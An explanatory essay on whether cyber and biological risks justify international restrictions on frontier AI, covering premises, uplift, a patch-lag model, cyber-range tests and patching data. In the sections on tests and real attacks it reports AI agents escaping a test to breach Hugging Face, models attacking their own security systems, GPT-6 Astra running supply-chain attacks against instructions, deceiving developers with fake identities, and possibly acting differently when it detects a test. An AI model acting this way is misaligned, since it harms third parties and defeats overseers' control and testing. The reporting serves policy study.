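# Cyber and biological risk as grounds for restricting frontier AI internationally

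## The argument and its terms

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Frontier models write and repair code and answer questions about biology, so they may also help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Some scientists, company heads and legislators argue that these dangers reach every country, so no government should decide alone which systems companies build or release. They want some form of international restriction, meaning a limit on building, releasing or using AI that binds or affects actors in more than one country.

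The argument that shared cyber and biological risks justify international limits on frontier AI needs five premises, and several words in those premises have more than one meaning.

### Frontier models and how governments mark them

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, defines frontier AI in much the same way and warns that the frontier moves quickly and is hard to draw. A model may do one task very well and fail at another that looks no harder.

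Governments therefore use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a stand-in for dangerous abilities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that rules tied directly to those abilities would be better, but developers often discover them only after training, sometimes after release, whereas they know the size of a training run beforehand. The common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds South Korean and Chinese rules near the same threshold and suggests a range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Any fixed threshold becomes less reliable as better algorithms produce the same ability with less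 computation. Belfield concedes that his proposals lose much of their point if algorithms improve a great deal or if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

### Two meanings of "cyber balance"

The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers succeed compared with how easily defenders prevent or repair the damage, when both sides put in equal effort. The cyber balance between states is instead how the ability to attack and defend networks is distributed across countries.

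A single decision about releasing a model can protect software users from attackers and also upset the balance of power between states. Suppose a company builds a model that finds flaws in widely used software, and gives it only to software makers and agencies in its own country a month before anyone else. Users of that software everywhere benefit, because the makers can repair flaws before attackers find them. But that country's intelligence services also learn, a month early, where other countries' networks are weak. An open release would have roughly the reverse effect, helping weaker states catch up a little but also helping criminals. The Federation of American Scientists lists both worries among the effects of AI's ordinary spread, since some states will adopt it faster and better than others, and people with little technical skill will be able to do more.

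### Biological risk, uplift and marginal risk

Biological risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its consequence. For example, if a hypothetical pandemic that would kill ten million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting in a given year, the expected loss would be ten thousand deaths a year. Security analysts often split probability into threat (who wants to do harm, and with what abilities) and vulnerability (the weaknesses they would exploit). The Federation uses this version but treats it as a rule of thumb, because attackers adapt to defences and the factors do not stay independent.

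AI can affect both the probability of a successful attack and its consequences. When attacks are rare, the yearly probability of a successful one is roughly the number of attempts that year times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when an AI system helps, so it affects the chance of success. Large uplift adds little risk if almost nobody tries. It adds more if people attempt a task they would otherwise have thought beyond them, and more still if a model helps someone design a worse pathogen, which would make a successful attack more harmful.

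Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools, including other models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has a 2 percent chance of success unaided, 9 percent with existing models and 10 percent with a new one. The new model's uplift is eight percentage points, but its marginal risk is one. A company deciding on a single release will naturally cite the smaller figure. But ten successive releases that each add one point would add ten in total, though no single decision would have looked dangerous. For an international restriction on all models above some level, the relevant comparison is between a future with those further releases and one without them.

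Once a developer releases an open-weight model, no restriction can recall it, because anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights") and run or modify the model. If one of the models that give the novice his 9 percent is open-weight and helps as much as the others, later restrictions cannot bring that figure below 9 percent.

### Why the two risks appear together, and where they part

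Belfield attributes the first wave of frontier AI rules to governments' fear that coming systems will help malicious actors make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. The GCSP commentary lists the same two risks first among four shared dangers, followed by mass persuasion and loss of control. Pairing them is reasonable because both are cases of misuse and both come from dual-use abilities (abilities that serve good and bad ends). One model may also have both abilities, in which case a rule about who may use it covers both risks.

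Cyber and biological risk differ most in what happens after something goes wrong. A defender who finds a software flaw can write a patch, and the danger from that flaw lasts for the patch lag, the time between finding the flaw and installing the patch on the affected systems. Defenders also have the same tools as attackers. Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and breached his company's infrastructure, and that the company had used AI in its defence. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, the company relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. The episode is evidence that frontier AI can be dangerous and that restricting it can hinder defenders.

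People can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. The pathogen spreads from person to person while researchers are still developing a vaccine, which must then be tested, manufactured and administered. AI may shorten the research, but it does less to speed up manufacturing and vaccination. Vaccination has made societies less vulnerable to polio, but that took long campaigns against a virus doctors already knew.

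Defenders can fix software more readily than they can protect people from a new pathogen, but the difference is one of degree. Hospitals and power plants may run unpatched software for years, and malware can spread faster than anyone can repair the systems it infects. NotPetya, which attackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread by itself through connected systems and did damage far beyond its original target. The difference still matters for policy, because giving a model to defenders first makes good sense if they can use the head start to fix software, and much less sense if they need a vaccine that does not exist yet.

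Evidence also accumulates faster for cyber risk than for biological risk. Criminals and states attack networks every day, so analysts can track trends, but biological attacks are so rare that this is hardly possible. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, treats this rarity as an argument in itself. He says that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, that they may infect the attacker, and that AI changes neither fact. He overstates the rarity by counting only two small uses, which leaves out Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War and the American anthrax letters of 2001. Fear of infecting its own side should also restrain a government more than it restrains a person who does not expect to survive.

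### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI makes cyber or biological risk worse.
2. The resulting harm crosses borders.
3. National measures do not contain it.
4. An international restriction would reduce it.
5. The costs and side effects of that restriction are acceptable.

Therefore, governments should adopt the restriction.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so a critic has to refute only one. The Federation describes a "mirage" camp that disputes the first, holding that people mistake narrow test scores for robust ability. If this camp is right, there is no added danger to restrict, though the Hugging Face breach makes its position harder to defend, at least for cyber risk. A second camp sees AI as a "normal technology" that is powerful but manageable and spreads slowly through institutions. Its members can accept the first premise and still reject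 a later one, for instance by arguing that better domestic security is enough.

The second premise is about a cross-border externality, meaning harm that one country's decision imposes on people elsewhere and that the country does not bear itself. Without such harm, each government would already have enough reason to regulate its own companies, and there would be no case for involving others. The NotPetya cyberattack and any pandemic easily meet this condition, but a burglar's use of a chatbot to break into a local firm's computers does not.

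A critic can accept that harm crosses borders and still deny the third premise. They might argue that the few countries where frontier developers work could deal with the problem through their own laws (Belfield reckons that rules need to reach only five to ten companies), or that the countries at risk could protect themselves with faster patching and better disease surveillance. But Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

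Lewis challenges the fourth most strongly. He argues that an agreement needs a shared perception of the threat, which the nuclear powers had after the Cuban Missile Crisis but do not have about AI. He adds that an agreement without China would be worth little, and that China might join the talks mainly to slow the United States down. Some of these objections concern whether states would sign an agreement, rather than whether it would work once signed. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about the second question. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the building and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

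The fifth premise contains the argument's value judgement, because measuring risk cannot settle how much lost research or weakened defence is "acceptable", or to whom. Controls on dual-use technology tend to restrict harmless uses along with harmful ones. Lewis recalls that early attempts to restrict biological weapons went as far as considering limits on breweries, whose equipment can serve both purposes.

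The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who is 80 percent confident in each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent confident that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are not really independent, since, for example, people will accept greater drawbacks in the fifth if the danger in the first is worse. Even so, the conclusion may be far from obvious when each premise is plausible.

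Because the first premise contains an "or", the argument has to be made separately for cyber and for biological risk. Otherwise, someone could support premise 1 with evidence about hacking, premise 2 with the possibility of a pandemic and premise 4 with a ban on bioweapons, without showing that any single risk satisfies all five premises. The argument also has to be made separately for each proposed restriction, because the last two premises always concern a particular restriction.

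Rejecting the argument from cyber and biological risk does not refute its conclusion. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio warned the Council of three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. The argument here concerns only the first, so someone who rejects it might still favour the same restriction because of the other two.

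### What a restriction restricts, and who imposes it

A restriction on **use** forbids people from doing certain things with a model but leaves the model on the market. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that states begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would require little of governments that have already renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. By itself, it would also do little to stop terrorists, who would not comply with it.

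A restriction on **access or release** governs who gets a model and when. Under staged access, selected users, usually defenders, get it before everyone else. Belfield describes a stricter form, the release gate, where a regulator reviews independent tests and decides whether the company may deploy the model. A ban on publishing the weights of certain models is also a restriction of this kind, but it works only if it is in place before the weights are published.

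A restriction on **development** applies before the model exists. Regulators might have to approve each large training run in advance, or governments might set a compute cap, a ceiling on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. Preventing a model from being built also prevents its theft or leak, which a release gate does not, but it gives up every beneficial use the model would have had. Some proposals fit more than one category. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI, and a licence can apply to training, release or both.

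Each kind of limit can come about by agreement among states or through one state's own rules when these have effects abroad. The usual example of the second route is American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which affect what Chinese companies can train even though China never consented to them. Belfield's proposal combines the two routes. Members would agree by treaty to have an international agency certify their domestic regimes, and states without a certified regime, including those outside the treaty, could not import advanced chips.

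Much international cooperation on AI restricts nothing in this sense. In November 2026, several governments and seven companies backed a call from Paris for independent evaluations and better incident reporting, but the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release and expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

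### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Those who call for limits disagree about what to limit. Amodei proposes banning one use as a first step, while Bengio wants licences. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She addressed her demand to Congress, so it would restrict AI internationally only if it had effects abroad or other states joined.

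The Trump administration rejects global regulation outright. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international bodies should share good practice and help states build capacity at home, which amounts to denying the third or fifth premise. Lewis disputes the first premise for biological weapons and the fourth for any agreement that China doesn't join. The GCSP commentary is harder to place because it raises the same alarm about cyber and biological misuse and predicts that the major powers will converge on compute thresholds, testing before release and incident reports, but argues that those instruments should stay narrow and opposes using them as a licence for sweeping global regulation.

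## How frontier AI affects attackers and defenders in cyberspace

Frontier AI gives attackers and defenders much the same new ability. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser is as useful to the company that makes the browser as it is to a thief. So a list of things a model can break into does not by itself show that frontier AI makes cyber risk worse. Defenders may find the flaw first, and then the outcome depends on whether they can repair it in time. The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that attackers have gained more so far against a large part of the world's software, because models have sped up finding flaws much more than anyone has sped up repairing them. Companies that maintain their own software well are an important exception.

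### From discovery to attack or repair

Nearly all large programs contain flaws that their makers don't know about. An attacker who finds one still has to write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent), choose targets and get into their systems. An exploit used before the maker has a patch ready is called a zero-day. Defending against the same flaw takes more work. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the software's maintainers, and write, test and publish a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it.

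AI models help both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. They also help people write exploits faster, which mostly benefits attackers, although defenders use trial exploits to check that a flaw is real. Srinivas L, joint chief executive of the security company 63SATS Cybertech, told The Telegraph India that turning a software crash into a reliable exploit used to take a senior researcher, and that AI now does this competently without a human stepping in between steps.

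Defenders gain less from AI in the later steps. Models can propose patches, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's programme for finding flaws in important software, identifies the human capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck. Installation is also slow, because administrators want to test updates first, and they have some reason to. Microsoft's April update often failed on one version of Windows Server and could send some servers into a restart loop, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

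Waiting to install a patch is increasingly risky, because attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

Defenders' practices for disclosing flaws date from a time when flaws were found more slowly. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while its maintainers write a patch, which is safe only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, have seen several cases where an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. They now publish fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). News of a flaw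 can also leak. In November, news of a serious Java flaw leaked before the planned announcement, and the maintainers had to publish fixes the same afternoon, Hackaday reports. The research firm involved had also lost control of information about a PHP flaw a month earlier.

### A simple model of the race

The following model covers a single flaw and uses invented numbers for illustration. Attackers find the flaw at a rate of *a* per month and defenders at a rate of *d* per month. At a rate of 0.02, a side would need 50 months on average to find it. Once defenders have found it, they need *L* months (the patch lag) to repair it everywhere.

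Defenders find the flaw first with probability d/(a + d). They then need attackers to miss it for another *L* months, which has probability e^(−aL). Multiplying these gives the chance that the repair comes in time, so the chance that attackers find the flaw before then is:

P = 1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−aL)

| Case | a | d | L (months) | Chance that attackers find the flaw before repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
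| Before the model | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3 | 53% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 73% |
| Both search ten times faster and repair is ten times faster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 53% |
| Defenders alone have the model for six months | 0, then 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 27% |

When both sides search ten times faster, they remain equally likely to find a flaw first, but the attackers' chance of finding it before it is patched rises from 53 to 73 percent. The whole increase comes from the three-month patch lag, during which the attackers' chance of finding the flaw rises from about 6 to about 45 percent. Defenders can undo the increase by cutting the lag tenfold, to about nine days. Faster patching can't bring the attackers' overall chance below 50 percent, though, because attackers who search as fast as defenders will find half of all flaws first.

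To get the attackers' chance below 50 percent, defenders need to search faster than attackers or start earlier. The last case in the table gives defenders six months alone with the model. It needs a small extension of the formula because the attackers' rate changes at month six. Most of the benefit comes from flaws that defenders find in the first three months, since they can finish those repairs before attackers begin. The table's figure of 27 percent applies if attackers find nothing during the head start. If they keep searching with their old tools, at a rate of 0.02, their chance is 34 percent. The benefit also depends heavily on quick repair. With a patch lag of six months instead of three, and attackers again idle during the head start, their chance would be 50 percent.

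The model leaves out scanning before release, which favours defenders because a software maker can find and fix flaws in new code before attackers see it. Mozilla did this with version 150 of its Firefox browser and found 271 flaws, according to Help Net Security.

It also leaves out flaws that nobody repairs, perhaps because the maker has gone out of business or the device can't take updates. Because these flaws stay open indefinitely, attackers will eventually find them, and AI helps them do so sooner.

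Many attacks do not require a new flaw. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes an operation that targeted more than 1.4 million web domains through 27 already catalogued flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress. Attackers can also steal passwords or deceive staff, and finding more software flaws will not prevent that.

The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, as the OpenSSH maintainers observed. The patch lag will then be more dangerous than the formula implies.

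### What models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber ability partly with short, self-contained tasks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks at under 9 percent in 2023 and around 50 percent in 2025. By spring 2026, the leading models were passing most expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing.

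AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80 percent and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing roughly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

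These estimates become unreliable near the top of the range because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Still, leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on any single model.

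AISI tests models on longer attacks using "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out many steps in sequence. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the tests arguably don't show whether it could break into a defended network.

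AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

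AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) because more computation or a human helper could improve it. That is a fair description of the models' skill but a more doubtful prediction about real break-ins, because several conditions made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, that no human or AI team was responding to intrusions, and that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations use.

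Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may have been better secured than many real ones, which supports his view.

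OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, calls GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own risk scale. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two others that were previously unknown.

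This is strong evidence about one browser and one operating system, but weaker evidence about "many" critical systems. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the assessment and judged the result. A company may exaggerate its model's power for publicity, though here the designation required OpenAI to add safeguards and limit access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports outside tests on current commercial software and hardware. It found a substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on the "Elite" ones, so the best-protected targets may still be out of reach.

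In September AISI tested whether models would attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, for instance through malicious code slipped into a free program that thousands of companies use. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to clearly prohibit attacking such targets.

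The difference between 29.2 and 6.3 percent reflects willingness as well as skill, since GPT-5.5 may have been able to do the same but not tried. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block this activity, and says the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The result still shows a form of attack that a better patch wouldn't prevent, because it exploits a developer's trust in a stranger.

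### Attacks on real systems

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case of frontier agents getting into a real company. The agents escaped from an OpenAI test in which they were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to write exploits. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack.

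The criticism of the AISI ranges doesn't fully apply to this case, because Hugging Face is a working technology company that fought back. But it is a single case, and it is better evidence of what agents with weakened safeguards can do than of what a criminal could do with a subscription to an AI model.

OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, and the company called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later AISI published its supply-chain result, in which Astra attacked several times as often as Sol. The tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so both results may be correct. If they are, a model's good behaviour in one test doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

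Other accidents followed. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during its tests, after somebody left a test environment connected to the internet. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI's own agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

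There is less public detail about deliberate attacks. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit it had seen that criminals had developed with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale to get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and Google thinks that discovering the plan may have prevented this, according to The Telegraph India. Later in the year, AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported in early December that the British attack had kept millions of people from many online benefits services for at least five days and that the government had not named the attacker. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how much it helped them, because "AI-assisted" could mean that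 an agent ran the whole operation or that somebody used a chatbot to write an email.

### What defenders have found and repaired

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In the first month they found more than ten thousand that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Several said their rate of finding flaws had risen more than tenfold, as in the model above. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

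The results look very different for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Independent security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) checked 1,752 of those that the model rated serious and confirmed 90.6 percent as real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

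Anthropic says that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only flaws that already have a patch, and since the quick repairs come first, it will probably rise as the other 455 flaws are patched. It also excludes the time users take to install the patch. The maintainers were not necessarily slow, because most of the reports were still recent in May and the customary 90 days had not run out.

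The later figures are harder to excuse that way. Garrity's analysis for the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired flaws among the 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported 37,966 findings and 217 repairs by November. That is a repair rate of about 0.6 percent. This measure is harsh, since most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, but even among the roughly 5,100 unique flaws that the ledger lists as reported or fixed, only about 4 percent had a recorded repair.

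The ledger probably undercounts repairs. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But doubling or tripling the number of repairs would not change the overall conclusion.

Many findings may also matter less than Anthropic's first reports suggested. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and examined 34. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as low severity. If curl is typical, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, and maintainers are wasting a lot of time on it. But curl may be unusual,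 because it is old and has been inspected so carefully that few serious flaws are left to find.

Organisations that repair their own code do much better. Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a generally available model. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept the fixes. Microsoft published more than 1,400 fixes in October and nearly 1,100 in November, bringing its total for the year to more than 5,100. In 2025 it averaged around 100 a month. Hackaday reports that Microsoft attributes the volume to AI-driven searches.

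Attackers are known to have exploited very few of these flaws so far. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Attackers were already using one of the flaws in Microsoft's November batch of fixes. These low numbers are the best evidence that defenders of major products are keeping up, but the list can't include flaws that attackers are exploiting unnoticed. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, a program for managing servers, for more than two months before the maker released a fix.

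The evidence on patch lag is mixed. Software makers are publishing patches sooner. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, and Canonical lets some customers install AI-written patches for Ubuntu before its engineers have finished reviewing them. But users may not install patches any faster, and administrators now have about ten times as many Microsoft fixes to test each month. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The Hacker News reports that the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes is shrinking, but gives no measurement. When attackers began using an OpenSSH flaw in November, the US government gave its own agencies three days to install the fix. These examples suggest a direction but don't measure a trend, so it is uncertain whether patch lag has fallen anywhere near the tenfold needed to offset a tenfold increase in searching.

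### The Five Eyes warning and the doubters

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*. They advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, limit access, replace unsupported equipment and rehearse for breaches. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

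Some experts were less alarmed by the new models, though they were responding to Anthropic's claims and not to the Five Eyes statement. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Garrity accepts that AI is very useful for finding flaws but considers Glasswing's results underwhelming. In effect, both doubt that the newest model adds much risk. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws.

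The doubters were right to distrust the raw counts, and the repair figures have strengthened their case, but their argument is weaker for later models. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the same task to GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer models, and the success rate went from zero to 100 percent. The comparison directly measures what the newer models add, at least when a model works alone in a simulation. AISI did not measure how much they would help a skilled human attacker, who might have succeeded with older tools anyway.

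The Five Eyes agencies' advice is not new, and Haigh admits the same of the similar advice he gave in December. But organisations need to follow it faster than before. The NCSC now asks them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Which systems are safer, and for how long

Defenders have the best chance with software that has a well-funded maker and automatic updates, such as a major browser. The maker can scan code before release, often gets new models early and can send a patch to most users within days. For these products, the balance is probably close to even at the end of 2026, and it could favour defenders within a few years as makers fix old flaws. Anthropic also expects this shift, after a dangerous "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. AISI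 puts open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so defenders have a short head start, but it is long enough to be useful for products that are patched within days.

Open-source programs that depend on a few volunteers are worse off. Companies and attackers can both use AI to search the code for vulnerabilities without asking permission, but the maintainers still have to read the reports. Attackers have the advantage against these programs now, and will keep it until maintainers get more help or better-filtered reports. The danger extends well beyond the volunteers because commercial products contain a great deal of their code.

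Old industrial equipment is the most vulnerable, and AI-assisted patching does little to protect it. Operators may keep a machine for decades, can't easily stop it to install an update, and may find that its maker no longer supplies updates. There is still little evidence that current models can attack such equipment, and most of it comes from Mythos Preview's three successes in Cooling Tower. A longer head start for defenders would help protect this equipment only if operators used the time to disconnect or replace it, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. Until they do, each better model will increase attackers' advantage.

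Small organisations that rely on cloud services and automatic updates share in the protection of large software makers. Those that run their own servers probably have nobody to install a patch within hours or to notice an intruder. Many of them used to be safe because they weren't worth a skilled intruder's time, but they can no longer count on that if a model without safeguards can do several days of that intruder's work for a few hundred dollars. This isn't strictly a shift in the offence-defence balance, which assumes equal effort on both sides, because these organisations could never match an attacker's effort.

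## How frontier AI affects cyber power between states

Cyber defence can improve everywhere while one state gains a lead over the rest. Suppose that spies from country A and country B each have a 40 percent chance of getting into a given ministry in the other country. New models then help defenders in both countries, but A has the better models, so A's chance falls to 30 percent and B's to 5 percent. Both ministries are safer, but A is now six times as likely to succeed as B. If attacks instead became twice as easy for both countries, both would be less safe but neither would gain on the other.

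In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argues that relative ability decides contests between rivals, so even a small lasting edge will favour the stronger side. He imagines a defender securing a server with the two-year-old GPT-4o while an adversary probes it with Mythos. His argument is most convincing while attacks often succeed. If better defence cut the two chances above to 0.6 and 0.1 percent, A would still be six times as likely to succeed, but it would hardly ever get in. Cyber power also depends on skilled operators, not only on models, and a country that runs more of its economy online has more to lose.

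The case for international restriction depends on harms that states share. A shift in power is not automatically a shared harm, because one state's loss is usually another's gain, but it becomes one if it makes conflict more likely or leaves countries unable to protect their own networks. A few cases already show countries unable to protect their networks, while the argument that conflict becomes more likely is serious but still mostly theoretical.

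### A few companies decide who can defend

American and Chinese companies make the strongest models. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it also decided which defenders could use the model through Project Glasswing, whose first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in fifteen countries, according to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe. Most countries probably still had no organisation in the programme.

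Countries outside the programme benefit when its members fix widely used software, such as browsers. They benefit much less if their tax office or power grid runs on software nobody else uses, because no member has a reason to check it.

Governments can also overrule the companies. A US export order in June cut off foreigners' access to two newer Anthropic models. In February the US defence secretary had demanded unrestricted military use of Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The Department of Defense then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI won a military contract within hours. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europeans can't treat an American supplier's safety commitments as stable. But Anthropic kept both limits, so the dispute is better evidence of government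 pressure than of a company giving in to it.

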